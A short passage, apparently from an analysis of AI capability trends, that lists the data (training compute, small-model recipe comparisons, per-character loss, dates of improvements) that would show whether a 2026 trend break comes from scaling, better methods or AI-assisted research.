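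New models released in 2027 will help to separate the forecasts, but slowly. By the middle of the year, the highest and lowest differ by only 0.07, and GPT-4.5 showed that one unusually large model can be far below the trend. Other data would settle more of the question, and OpenAI already has most of it:

- **Training compute for each of the 13 models.** If compute jumped in early 2026, scaling explains much of the break. If it grew at its usual pace, better methods do.
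- **Small models trained with old and new methods.** Training the 2024 and 2026 recipes at the same few levels of compute would measure the efficiency gain directly, and would show whether it grows with scale.
- **Loss per character on several kinds of text.** This would remove the effect of the tokeniser and show whether the break is specific to code.
- **The date and origin of each major improvement.** A backlog predicts that people found most of them in 2024 and 2025. AI-assisted research predicts that many date from 2026 and that AI agents played a large part in finding them.
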